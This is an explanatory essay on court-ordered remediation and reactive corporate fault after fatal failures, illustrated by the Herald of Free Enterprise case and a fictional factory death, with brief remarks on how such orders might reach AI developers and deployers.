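# Court-ordered remediation after a fatal failure, and its application to AI developers

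## What can the law do when a company's operations kill someone?

In court-ordered remediation, a court orders a company to correct the conditions that led to a serious harm, and can punish the company again if it fails to do so. Courts more often impose a fine, which costs shareholders money but leaves managers free to decide whether to change the machine, the staffing or the chain of command that contributed to a death. A remediation order takes that decision away from them. The term covers any binding order of this kind, whether from a criminal court, a civil court or a regulator.

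The Australian lawyer Brent Fisse and criminologist John Braithwaite argued that the law should also blame a company for failing to respond properly after a harm. They called this failure reactive fault. Deaths involving self-driving cars and chatbots have since raised the question of whether remediation orders could be effective against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

In the simplest case, a court orders remediation after a conviction. But a death inside a large organisation often leads to no conviction for the death, even after a public inquiry has blamed the company. This is largely because of how criminal law decides whether an organisation is guilty.

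### Acts, guilty minds and attribution

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it, so it can own property, sue and stand trial. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), a review by the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, reports over 5,000 convictions of organisations in the year to September 2020, about 0.6% of all convictions, though the data are rough. Many were for strict liability offences, such as breaches of environmental or trading rules, where the prosecutor does not have to prove what anyone knew or intended.

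Manslaughter is harder to establish against a company. A serious crime usually has two elements. The act element is the physical side of the crime, including its consequences. The fault element is a guilty mind or, for some offences, extreme carelessness. A company has no body or mind, so it can have these elements only through attribution, the legal rules for treating a person's act or state of mind as the company's own. Walpole points out in *The Attribution Game* that attribution never fits companies perfectly, because a large company can reach decisions that differ from those of any one person in it.

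English courts settled on a narrow rule, the identification doctrine, under which a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has one. The phrase comes from a civil case of 1915, and in practice it covered board members and few others. The leading criminal case is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, from the early 1970s, which the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) sets out in detail. Tesco faced a charge under consumer law because a shop assistant had committed an offence and the branch manager had failed to supervise the assistant. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed Tesco to defend itself by blaming the manager, who in law was "another person". Tesco had hundreds of shops, and one judge thought it far from reasonable to say that every shop manager was the company. The doctrine therefore requires the company's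 thoughts to occur inside a single human being, as Belcher (2006) writes in *Imagining How a Company Thinks*.

US federal courts and many US states use a broader rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, an employer is liable for a crime that any employee, however junior, commits in the course of the job. The prosecutor must also show that the employee meant the crime to benefit the company, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

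### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured in and it capsized within minutes. The government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The official investigation report from September 1987 gives 188, the number of deaths confirmed at the time.

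Mr Justice Sheen, who led that investigation, severely criticised the ferry's operator. He found that everyone in management shared responsibility, that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, and that no single person had been in charge of safety. An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd and seven individuals with manslaughter.

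The company first argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, rejected this, so English law now accepted that a company could be tried for the crime. The prosecution then failed on the evidence, and the Law Commission used the transcript to explain why. The jury could convict the company only if it first found that an individual who embodied the company was personally guilty. The judge refused to allow aggregation, which means adding together the faults of several people when no one person's fault is enough alone. The prosecution therefore had to prove that at least one senior defendant had been reckless, either by giving no thought to an obvious and serious risk that the ship would sail with its doors open or by recognising that risk and taking it.

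The danger had to be obvious to a reasonably prudent person in the same line of work. Several of P&O's ships' masters testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described precautions they took that P&O did not, but none of them said that P&O's system created an obvious and serious danger. In October 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

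People usually cite the P&O case as proof that the identification doctrine lets large companies escape conviction. The doctrine does favour companies that spread responsibility widely, because if nobody senior is responsible for safety, nobody senior can be guilty of neglecting it. By 1996 English prosecutors had brought only four manslaughter cases against companies and had won one, against a one-man company whose managing director was plainly its directing mind. But the Law Commission also thought that the evidence against P&O would have been a problem for the prosecution even if the judge had permitted aggregation. The witnesses' failure to see an obvious danger suggested that P&O's way of working was not unique in the industry, and it is hard to prove that a company fell far below normal standards when those standards are poor.

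The trial might have gone further under the US rule of *respondeat superior*. The judge's direction did not cover the two most junior defendants, and the guilt of either could have counted against the company. The prosecutor would still have needed to show that the employee intended to benefit P&O, which is easier to argue for a fraud than for a door left open. The rule lets more employees' guilt count against a company, but it does not by itself allow a court to combine several people's lesser faults into a serious one.

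The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 eventually created a separate offence for deaths. An organisation is guilty if the way its activities are managed or organised causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. "Gross" means that the conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of the organisation. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure, but no individual has to be guilty of anything, and the prosecution can now add together the failings of several people, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Corporate Manslaughter*. Sentencing guidelines set fines of £180,000 to £20 million. After a conviction for corporate manslaughter or a health and safety offence, a UK court can also make a remedial order, which requires the offender to fix specific failings.

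A second reform, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, took effect on 29 June 2026. It makes a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The company is guilty even if it did not stand to gain, and having reasonable procedures in place is no defence, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*. It is uncertain how much prosecutors will use the section. A narrower version for economic crimes had been in force since December 2023, but prosecutors had brought no cases under it by May 2026, according to Slaughter and May. Section 250 also still requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, so the 2007 Act remains the better fit where fault is spread across an organisation, as it was at P&O.

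### Four routes to an order

A manslaughter conviction is the hardest of several routes to a remediation order. The table lists the main ones in the UK and the United States.

| Route | Who must prove what | What follows disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence after conviction | The prosecutor must prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt. | In the UK, breach of a remedial order is a new offence, with a further fine. In the US, the court can tighten the conditions or sentence the company again. |
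| Civil injunction | A claimant, who may be a victim or a public authority, must usually prove it more likely than not that the company has broken a legal duty or is about to. | The court can punish the company for contempt, by a fine or by seizing its assets. Responsible individuals can go to prison. |
| Regulator's order | The regulator needs the grounds that its statute lays down, such as a breach of safety law or a serious risk. It often needs no trial first, but the company can appeal. | Usually a financial penalty or a prosecution for the disobedience itself. |
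| Agreement under threat of prosecution | The prosecutor does not have to prove guilt at a trial. The company accepts terms, and in the UK a judge must approve them. | The prosecutor can revive the suspended charges. |

The American counterpart of the remedial order is corporate probation, a sentence that puts a convicted company under court supervision, with conditions. Those conditions sometimes include a monitor, an outsider who checks whether the company is meeting its obligations and reports the findings.

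Regulators can act fastest. A British health and safety inspector who believes an activity carries a risk of serious injury can issue a notice stopping it, immediately if necessary. A company that defies the notice commits a crime. The inspector does not have to show that anyone was guilty of a death, or even that someone has died.

A deferred prosecution agreement suspends criminal charges while a company carries out promised reforms, sparing both sides a trial. In the UK, these agreements are largely limited to economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, so prosecutors cannot offer one for corporate manslaughter. US prosecutors are not restricted to a list of permitted offences.

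An injunction is a civil court order to do or stop doing something, and it mainly governs future conduct. A past death may entitle the family to compensation, but a court will generally want evidence of a continuing or threatened wrong before it grants an injunction. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which the court can punish. English courts require proof of contempt beyond reasonable doubt, and a company can defend itself by arguing that the order was too vague to follow. A claimant who wants an enforceable order therefore has to work out in some detail what the company should do.

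Attributing employees' conduct to a company can be much easier once a court has made an order. In a 1994 case against Pioneer Concrete, the Director General of Fair Trading had obtained an injunction to stop the company giving effect to certain unlawful trade agreements. Management told staff to obey, but some employees made forbidden agreements without its knowledge. The House of Lords held the company responsible. Its compliance system could reduce the penalty but gave it no defence, and Lord Nolan said that a company could escape liability only by "completely effective preventive measures". By contrast, a branch manager's failure had not counted as Tesco's own. The ruling against Pioneer depended partly on the statute involved, and the injunction itself covered acts by the company's "servants or agents", so the ruling is not necessarily a rule for every order. It does suggest that a court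 can hold a company to a clear order without finding a director at fault.

### Models, products and the companies behind them

An order has to name a company and tell it what to change. With AI, both depend on how the technology reaches the public.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the numbers. The product is what people use, such as a chatbot app or a self-driving car. It contains a model along with the screen, any stored history of past conversations, the company's standing instructions to the model, and safeguards. A safeguard is a protection built around a model, such as an age check, a filter or a referral to a human reviewer. The same model can behave quite differently in a homework helper and a companion app.

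Legislators already write rules for both AI models and the services people use. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists a ban on AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material and a power to bring chatbots under the country's online safety law.

The developer is the firm that builds the model, and the deployer is the firm that uses it in a product or service. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it develops the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. But many deployers pay for access to a model that another company built and runs on its own computers. Such a deployer can rewrite the model's standing instructions, add a filter or withdraw its product, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain the model or cut off a customer's access, though it may know little about who is using the customer's product or what has gone wrong there.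 If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies people already have.

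## How does Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme work?

Courts usually convict a company before ordering it to reform. Fisse and Braithwaite proposed giving the order first. Once a prosecutor had proved that a company's operations caused a harm, the court would tell the company to find out what went wrong, discipline those responsible, put things right and report back. Criminal punishment would then depend largely on how well the company did this.

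In *Crime, Responsibility and Corporate Society* (1994), Fisse and Braithwaite describe the two problems they wanted to solve. The first is that prosecutors often charge the company because this is easier than working out which employees to charge, so individuals escape. The second is that the punished company is supposed, in theory, to discipline its own people, but the law does little to ensure this. The company may simply pay the fine because that is cheapest.

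### Blame for the response

Criminal law is normally concerned with proactive fault, which is blame for what a company did or failed to do before or at the time of the harm. The case against P&O collapsed because the prosecution could not prove this kind of fault.

Fisse's *Reconstructing Corporate Criminal Law* (1983) sets out a test for reactive fault. A company is at reactive fault if people acting for it commit the act element of an offence and it then unreasonably fails to take satisfactory steps to correct the problem or prevent a repeat. Braithwaite's *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022) gives a looser version, based on the company's good faith and its "good deeds to right the wrongs". A company fails this version unless it repairs the harm, reforms itself and checks that the reforms are working. A cover-up is also strong evidence of reactive fault.

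Reactive fault can be much easier to prove. In *Making the Buck Stop*, Fisse and Braithwaite (1994) argue that a company can be to blame either for its policy or for inexcusably falling below the standard expected of a company in its position. Hardly any company has a policy of killing its workers, and the decisions that make a workplace dangerous may have been made in several departments over many years. After a death, though, the company has to decide how to respond to a danger it now knows about. If the directors choose to leave a machine as it is, that choice is company policy, and the minutes of their meeting may well record it. They can no longer argue, as P&O's witnesses did, that the risk had never occurred to them.

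### The steps

The scheme begins with a harm that would be a crime if the company also had the required guilty mind. The prosecutor has to prove the act element, for instance that the company ran an unguarded machine that killed someone, but does not have to find a director with a guilty mind. The act also has to count as the company's own, and Fisse proposed statutory rules for attributing it in a 1991 article.

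The court then makes a remediation order. In the version Fisse and Braithwaite developed in *The Allocation of Responsibility for Corporate Crime* (1988), the company must investigate who was responsible, discipline them and report to the court on what it has done. This version concentrates on people, whereas Fisse's 1983 definition also covers preventive measures. A useful order after a death needs both, because disciplining a manager does not fix unsafe equipment.

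The scheme lets the suspected company run the investigation, mainly because the company knows its own records and reporting lines, while an outsider may spend years trying to work out who decided what. The company can also question its staff and move or dismiss them without a criminal trial. Prosecutors never have enough time or money to investigate every company thoroughly, so the scheme lets them concentrate on checking the result.

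The obvious danger of letting a company investigate itself is that senior managers will blame someone junior. In earlier research on drug companies, Braithwaite found three with what he called a "Vice President Responsible for Going to Jail", an executive whose role included taking the blame if the company got into trouble. The American scholar William Laufer calls the general practice reverse whistleblowing, because managers report their subordinates.

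Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993) includes outside supervision and monitoring, along with safeguards against scapegoating. The company would also name in advance the people responsible for carrying out the reforms it had agreed to, which makes it harder to pick a culprit later if those reforms aren't carried out. This helps less with the original death, where the company may still be choosing whom to blame. For that, Braithwaite suggests using an independent lawyer overseen by a regulator, and including victims' representatives in the negotiations.

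An order also needs a deadline, because otherwise the company can always claim to be still working on its response. At the deadline, the court compares the report with what has actually changed. If the response is satisfactory, the company avoids a conviction. If the company has covered up the truth or offered a scapegoat, it and its senior managers can face criminal liability.

### A death at a factory

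Suppose a metal-stamping press kills a machine operator at a fictional company, Calder Pressings. The press has a light curtain, a row of beams that should stop the machine when an arm breaks one. A fitter switched it off months ago because it kept stopping the press for no reason. The plant manager knew it was off but wanted to keep up production. The finance director twice refused to pay for new sensors without asking what they were for.

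A manslaughter prosecution might be hard to win, because each of these people is responsible for only part of the failure. Under Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, the prosecutor proves that Calder ran the press without a working guard and that this caused the death. The court gives Calder 90 days to find out why the guard was off, check all 60 of its presses, make them safe, discipline those responsible, compensate the family and submit a report. It also appoints a monitor and makes Calder name a board member who will answer for the work.

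In one version of the story, Calder complies. Its investigators find that the light curtains have been failing at every plant and that staff have switched off 11 of them. Calder stops the 11 affected presses and replaces the sensors. It changes its budget rules so the finance department can no longer veto safety repairs. The plant manager loses their job and the finance director loses a year's bonus. The fitter, who had reported the faulty sensors to the plant manager, gets a warning. The monitor visits two plants unannounced, interrupts the beams on a sample of presses and sees each machine stop.

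The court accepts the report, and Calder avoids a corporate conviction for the death, but it has had to pay for the repairs and compensate the family. The prosecutor can still charge any individual whose own conduct was a crime.

In the other version, Calder's lawyers produce a report within a week, blaming the fitter and hinting that the operator was careless. Calder fires the fitter, and everyone on the factory floor watches a safety video. After the 90 days, the monitor finds that nine of the 11 presses are still running without a guard. The monitor also finds an email in which the finance director told plant managers to put off the repairs until the court had lost interest.

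The judge could give Calder a short extension and summon the chair of the board. If Calder still does nothing, the prosecutor charges it with the second-stage offence of failing to carry out the order. This case is far simpler than the manslaughter case would have been, because the prosecutor needs only the order, its date, the monitor's findings and the email. Calder faces a heavy fine and a period of court supervision, and the finance director may face a separate charge.

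Real cases will often fall in between. Calder might replace the sensors in good faith, but metal dust might block the new ones too. The presses would still be dangerous, but on Fisse's definition the company is at fault only if its failure was unreasonable. If Calder tested the new sensors, noticed the problem and asked for more time, it should probably get it. If it never tested them, its good intentions would be a much weaker excuse.

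### What does the second stage punish?

Later writers disagree about whether Calder's conviction would be for the death or for disobeying the court. Fisse and Braithwaite's own versions differ too. Fisse's 1983 definition is closer to a conviction for the death. Under it, the prosecutor has proved the act element of the original offence, and the company's poor response supplies the missing fault element. Bant's essay collection *The Culpable Corporate Mind* (2023) groups Fisse's later chapter, "Reactive Corporate Fault", with other models of attribution, which also suggests a theory about guilt for the original offence.

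The procedure in Fisse and Braithwaite's joint work fits the second view better. The court makes an order, and the company's failure to comply with it is the crime that triggers punishment. The original offence still matters, because the court could not have made the order without it and because a good response spares the company a conviction for that offence.

A manslaughter conviction publicly holds the company responsible for a death and carries a penalty to match. But criminal law normally requires the guilty mind to exist at the time of the act. If Calder's directors decide in June to ignore the court, it is hard to see how that decision makes them guilty of a death in January. A separate offence of failing to comply with the court's order avoids this problem, since the decision and the disobedience happen together. However, it may sound like a paperwork offence, and a legislature might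 therefore set a low maximum fine.

In its court-order form, the scheme is better read as treating disobedience as a separate offence. UK law also makes it a separate offence to disobey a remedial order, although there the order comes after a conviction. Braithwaite's 2022 definition fits either reading. He also refers to the "reactive acquittal" of chief executives, meaning that a good response could clear them of blame for the earlier failure.

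Prosecutors can still rely on proactive fault. If they had found an email from before the death in which Calder's board discussed the disabled guards and decided to leave them off, they could charge the company with corporate manslaughter. Reactive fault is most useful when no such evidence exists. Whether it is fair to rely on it in those cases is a separate question.

### Holding everyone responsible to account

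Under the accountability principle, everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it. Braithwaite includes the company, the division where the crime took place, the board and individual executives. He also includes outsiders who made the crime possible, such as auditors, and sometimes the company's suppliers or customers. Most of them would not face a criminal charge, but they might lose their jobs, compensate victims or pay a civil penalty.

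Fisse and Braithwaite wanted to reach both companies and individuals because punishing only one leaves gaps. In *Making the Buck Stop*, they argue that prosecuting individuals is not enough because there are too many cases for the authorities to handle, and companies can shelter suspects or treat them as expendable. The people who committed an offence may also have no power to prevent another. Dismissing Calder's fitter would not stop the light curtains from failing, and if the court only fines Calder, the plant manager and finance director can carry on as before.

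Pressure on the company can also help the authorities reach individuals, a point Braithwaite credits to two American law professors, Jennifer Arlen and John Coffee. A board that feels it owes its position to a powerful chief executive may be reluctant to act against them, but it has a much stronger reason to act when the company itself is in danger. Braithwaite adds that in some early Australian cases, companies gave up evidence against individuals only when it was clear that they would be held accountable too.

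Braithwaite reports that rules meant to deter shipping companies from spilling oil had almost no effect, while a system aimed at the firms that insured and certified the ships was 98% effective. An insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous ship and has less to lose by insisting on repairs than the owner does. He also reports that an Australian campaign against multinational companies that shifted their profits abroad concentrated on the big accounting firms, and brought in $1 billion in extra tax for every $1 million it cost. These results support looking beyond the company causing a harm for someone able to prevent it, but they are weaker evidence for self-investigation under a court order, which neither case involved.

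Braithwaite also argues that a broader response to one oil spill might have prevented a worse one. In 2009, a well in the Timor Sea, off Australia, leaked for 75 days. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an 86-day spill. According to Braithwaite, the contractor Halliburton had cemented both wells, and both were impossible to cap for the same reasons. He thinks Australia should have demanded reports on Halliburton's deep-water cementing worldwide, instead of settling for a conviction and a fine.

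The example shows how narrow an ordinary sentence can be. But the Timor Sea leak ended less than six months before the explosion, so a court would have had little chance of hearing a case, ordering a worldwide review and acting on the results in time. A regulator with emergency powers might have been fast enough. An Australian authority would also have needed cooperation from the United States to act on a well in American waters.

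### The enforcement pyramid

The accountability principle covers who should answer for a harm, and the enforcement pyramid sets out how much pressure to put on them. Braithwaite developed the pyramid with the American law professor Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, it suspends and finally revokes the company's licence. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to settle most cases.

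In their 1993 book, Fisse and Braithwaite fitted remediation into a pyramid of this kind. A company could give an assurance that it would reform, sign an agreement or receive a court order, and the authorities could escalate if it failed to comply. Even after a death, they could therefore try other measures before a court order. Calder might have fixed its presses after an inspector's visit, leaving the court much less to do.

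Escalation can also mean involving more people before punishing anyone. Braithwaite describes a case he saw as a regulator at the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. A company's chief executive refused to cooperate in meetings about repairing the harm the company had caused. The commission brought in the chair of the board, who fired the chief executive. The chair then agreed to enforceable undertakings, which are promises that a court can enforce. Braithwaite says they were tougher than anything a court would have imposed.

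That approach depends on companies believing that something worse will follow if they refuse. Braithwaite's account of the drug company Pfizer shows how it can fail. Pfizer signed a corporate integrity agreement, a set of promises about its future conduct, and then offended again. It signed a second, whistleblowers revealed more offences, and prosecutors negotiated a third. This was followed by a deferred prosecution agreement over alleged corruption in eight countries. In 2020 the US Department of Justice opened an investigation into possible breaches of that agreement.

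Pfizer was too important to push to the top of the pyramid. It held patents on life-saving medicines, so excluding it from public health programmes would have hurt patients. Its managers had good reason to expect another round of negotiation whatever they did.

Small companies present a different difficulty because the manager may also be the owner. Arlen has pointed out that such a manager is unlikely to cooperate with an investigation that will probably name them in its report. The firm may also have too little money to pay a large fine, and the owner can let it go bankrupt and start another. If Calder belonged to its plant manager, the court could hardly count on the board to remove the person responsible.

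The scheme needs both the accountability principle and the pyramid. Without the principle, Calder could satisfy the court by dismissing its fitter. Without the higher levels of the pyramid, it could ignore the order and treat any penalty as a business expense.

### How much punishment is enough?

In his 2022 article, Braithwaite keeps the accountability principle and adds a limit on punishment. The limit is minimally sufficient punishment, the amount that prevents enough crime to maximise freedom, and no more. He defines freedom as not being at the mercy of someone else's power, whether that is a violent neighbour, a reckless company or the state. He does not count retribution, the idea that offenders should suffer because they deserve to, as a reason to punish.

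This would mean much less punishment for most offenders. Braithwaite thinks that even the countries with the lowest imprisonment rates should release 90% of their prisoners. He would cut punishment gradually until there was evidence that the cuts were causing more crime. He wants more punishment for companies, because he thinks they are almost never punished.

One of his examples comes from Australian care homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 90% of the homes had no COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Most of the homes with many deaths had ignored their legal duty to plan for infection control. No care company was prosecuted, and Braithwaite was more troubled that the country did not even discuss prosecution.

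Braithwaite does not want to prosecute every offence, however. Negotiated deals resolved 98% of criminal charges against US companies in 2020, according to figures he takes from the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and W. Robert Thomas. He suggests that prosecuting just 2% of the serious corporate offences that the authorities detect might be nearly enough, but he offers no calculation to support this guess.

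The evidence for the wider approach is somewhat better. Braithwaite relies on a 2016 research review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found little evidence that punishment alone deters corporate crime and more support for combining it with other measures. He also cites a 1978 study by Don Waldman, which found that convicted companies made their most expensive changes before trial. If so, the threat of prosecution can achieve a good deal before sentencing. But companies may also make changes mainly to impress the court, and Braithwaite acknowledges that this was one of their motives.

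The 2022 article also puts less weight on deterring companies with penalties than earlier versions of the pyramid did. At the top, Braithwaite now emphasises incapacitation, taking away an offender's ability to commit the crime, as when a medical board bans a reckless doctor. In the middle he puts self-incapacitation, where a company under pressure gives up its own ability to offend. KPMG, the accounting firm, did something similar in 2005 by shutting down its entire private tax practice as part of a deal with US prosecutors.

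Fisse objected that many of these measures help a company behave well more than they stop it from behaving badly, and Braithwaite calls the criticism fair. Calder's new sensors, for example, would not prevent the company from running a dangerous press, since a fitter could switch them off again, but they would remove the main reason for doing so.

Braithwaite sees deferred prosecution agreements as a promising way to put the scheme into practice. They bring him nearer to punishing the original offence, since the suspended charges are for that offence. The threat of prosecution works only if the prosecutor has a good case on those charges. In a death like the one at Calder, where fault is hard to prove, a company might reasonably doubt the threat and refuse to comply. A court order that made non-compliance an offence in itself would give the authorities more leverage.

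With either method, a company may produce reforms that exist mainly on paper. Braithwaite's research team had encouraged Australian care homes to hire consultants to help them improve. Many consultants arrived with checklists, made a few changes that residents would notice and ran a poor survey to show that care was better. Inspectors found the same problems on their next visit. In the United States, the law professor Brandon Garrett studied 255 corporate settlements and found that only 55 included an evaluation of whether the company's compliance programme worked.

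Braithwaite would make such evaluations compulsory and prosecute companies that tried to cheat on them. Where the authorities already know about the offence, he would also publish the reports. Families of care home residents, or the press operators at Calder, could then tell the regulator if the improvements had stopped as soon as the inspectors left.

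## Is it fair to judge a company by what it does after a death?

None of the five main objections to reactive fault defeats the whole scheme, but two of them, about incentives and condemnation, are good reasons to keep ordinary criminal liability alongside it.

### The timing of the fault

Criminal law normally requires a guilty mind at the time of the act, so Calder's refusal in June to repair its presses cannot easily make the company guilty of a death in January.

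The American philosopher Peter French gave the best reply in *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility* (1984). He argued, using the example of an air crash, that we can hold someone morally accountable for harm they did not intend if they fail to change the behaviour that caused it.

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus in clear air, killing all 257 people on board. About six hours before departure, the airline had changed the coordinates that guided the plane. The change moved the end of the route 27 miles east, so the plane headed for the mountain instead of down a wide stretch of water. Nobody told the crew, and the polar light probably stopped them from recognising the slope ahead. A Royal Commission blamed the airline's administrative procedures, which relied on spoken instructions. French did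 not think that relying on them made the airline morally responsible for the crash, because nobody in charge had knowingly accepted the risk of such a disaster. But if the airline had kept relying on them afterwards, French's principle would allow us to blame it for the crash as well as for the continuing danger.

A refusal to change can be evidence of an earlier attitude. If managers keep a system that has just killed 257 people, they may never have cared much about safety. But suppose Calder's owners sell the company in March and the new owners refuse to repair the presses in June. Their refusal is inexcusable, but it isn't evidence of what the old management thought in January. French's principle would still let us blame Calder for the death, since it is the same company. That may be acceptable as moral criticism, but it is much harder to accept as grounds for a manslaughter conviction,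 because the court would be finding Calder guilty of a grave crime because of a decision nobody had made when the operator died.

Fisse and Braithwaite might answer that responsibility is a tool for controlling behaviour and does not depend on any deep fact about a company's mind. Their scheme also gives companies a fair chance to avoid punishment by acting well after the harm. But a conviction for the death would still misdescribe what the company did. The timing objection therefore succeeds against that conviction, but not against a separate offence of disobeying the court.

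Another solution is a better test of whether the company was at fault at the time of the death. *Some reflections on the "corporate offender" in criminal law* (Laufer and Sousa, 2026) suggests starting from "constructive fault", which depends on whether the company behaved reasonably. *The Body Corporate* (Diamantis, 2020) explains that Laufer would measure a company's culpability by comparing it with average companies acting in similar ways. A court could apply this test without finding a guilty director or waiting to see how the company responded to the death.

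The P&O trial suggests, though, that comparing a company with the average in its industry can excuse carelessness when most of the industry is careless. Gobert (1998), in *Controlling Corporate Criminality*, insists that industry-wide negligence should never be an excuse, but this test makes it one unless the court can also condemn the average company's conduct. Reactive fault has an advantage here because once a company knows how its own equipment killed someone, it cannot defend doing nothing by pointing out that its competitors use the same equipment.

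### A free first death

Companies take care partly because they expect punishment if something goes wrong. If reactive fault replaced ordinary criminal liability, a company would expect only a court order after a first death and could avoid punishment by obeying it, so it would have less reason to spend money on preventing that death.

Gobert describes the calculation a company might make. Suppose the maximum fine for an offence is twice the profit from committing it. A company that cares only about money will commit the offence if it thinks the chance of detection and conviction is below 50%.

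The same reasoning applies to Calder, with invented figures. Replacing its faulty sensors now would cost £1 million and eliminate the risk of a press killing someone in the next ten years. If Calder waits, that risk is 10%. After a death, it would pay £2 million in compensation and lost production, £1 million for the repairs it had put off, and £500,000 for an investigation and a monitor. The example assumes that Calder would obey the order, has no insurance and cares only about money. It also ignores interest and the possibility of a second death.

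A death would cost Calder £3.5 million, so the expected cost of waiting is 10% of that, or £350,000. Waiting saves £650,000 on average. The order accounts for only £150,000 of the expected cost. The rest is compensation and lost production, which Calder would face even without the scheme.

Now suppose that prosecutors can also charge Calder with manslaughter for its conduct before the death, and that a conviction would bring a £10 million fine. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of conviction if someone dies.

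| What Calder expects after a death | Expected cost of waiting | Compared with repairing now for £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| An order only | £350,000 | Waiting saves £650,000 |
| An order and a 20% chance of the fine | £550,000 | Waiting saves £450,000 |
| An order and a 65% chance of the fine | £1,000,000 | No difference |
| An order and a 90% chance of the fine | £1,250,000 | Waiting costs £250,000 more |

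Keeping proactive liability always makes waiting less attractive, but in this example it changes Calder's decision only if the chance of conviction is above 65%. That is a high threshold, especially because Fisse and Braithwaite designed their scheme for cases where fault is hard to prove.

A court could try to make up for a low chance of conviction with a larger fine. If that chance were 20%, the fine would have to be over £32.5 million, which is above the UK guideline maximum for corporate manslaughter and might bankrupt Calder. Diamantis argues in *Clockwork Corporations* (2018) that this problem leads to too little punishment overall. Fines large enough to deter or to match the harm could put many companies out of business, so prosecutors offer deferred prosecution agreements instead. Gobert adds that innocent employees would lose their jobs if a company closed. He likes John Coffee's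 proposal for an "equity fine", under which the company would issue new shares and the court would sell them to raise money for victims. This would take no cash from the business, but a company could still treat it as a cost and weigh it against the profits of breaking the law.

Even without reactive fault, companies have sometimes faced only a very small penalty for a first death. Gobert describes a case, reported in 1995, in which a platform at British Steel collapsed and killed a worker. The trial judge fined the company £100, and British Steel appealed. The Court of Appeal called the fine "derisory" but had no power to raise it. Even if conviction were certain, a fine of that size would add only £10 to Calder's expected cost of waiting. A remediation order would add £150,000.

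A better way to encourage early repairs is to punish dangerous conditions before anyone dies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an inspector finds the disabled guards first, makes Calder spend £1 million on repairs, and successfully prosecutes it for a safety offence, getting it fined £1 million. The expected cost of waiting is then £1 million, even without counting the cost of a possible death. Without inspections, the threat is much weaker. As Braithwaite notes, deterrence is close to zero when detection is rare and the expected punishment is small compared with the benefit.

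Gobert would also reward companies for taking care beforehand by giving them a due diligence defence. A company could escape conviction by proving that it had banned the conduct, had a generally effective system for detecting breaches, and had reported its own offence before the authorities found out. This would give Calder a reason to check its guards in advance. But the reporting condition fits fraud better than a workplace death, because the authorities usually hear about a death almost immediately.

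Real managers may care about their workers or fear bad publicity, so the example probably exaggerates the temptation to wait. It may also exaggerate the effect of fines. Laufer (2017), in *The Missing Account of Progressive Corporate Criminal Law*, notes that systematic reviews have found no systematic evidence that the criminal law deters companies. If the threat of prosecution has little effect, replacing it would do little harm. But prosecutors have rarely threatened companies with punishment that was both likely and heavy, so it would be rash to conclude that such a threat would not work.

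The objection therefore holds against a regime that relies on reactive fault alone. A mixed regime does better if obeying the order reduces the penalty for the death without ruling out a prosecution. If obedience guaranteed immunity, Calder could plan to obey, and the first row of the table would apply to it again. However, a company may investigate itself less honestly if prosecutors can use what it finds. Lawmakers could limit this by promising a large reduction in the fine for a full account, but this would weaken the deterrence they were trying to keep.

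### A verdict on the killing

The operator's family may want a court to declare that Calder wrongly killed someone. If one purpose of criminal law is to publicly condemn serious wrongs, the scheme can fail the family whether Calder avoids conviction or is convicted only of disobeying the court.

Court-ordered remediation could even improve the company's reputation. Gobert describes an American petroleum company that a court ordered to clean up a water source it had polluted. The company then made television advertisements about its environmental record. In another US case, a judge ordered a convicted construction company to pay for a university professorship in ethics, though an appeal court reversed the order. Calder could advertise its new sensors, as the petroleum company did its environmental record.

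Gobert's remedy is an adverse publicity order, which makes a company announce its offence at its own expense. Under one such order, the American Caster Corporation took out an advertisement in the Los Angeles Times about its illegal dumping of toxic waste. The advertisement included the words "We should know. We got caught!" and the news that the company's president and vice president were in jail. A court could require Calder to publish that its unguarded press had killed someone, along with the repairs it had promised. This would prevent Calder from presenting the repairs as generosity, but it would not be a verdict of guilt.

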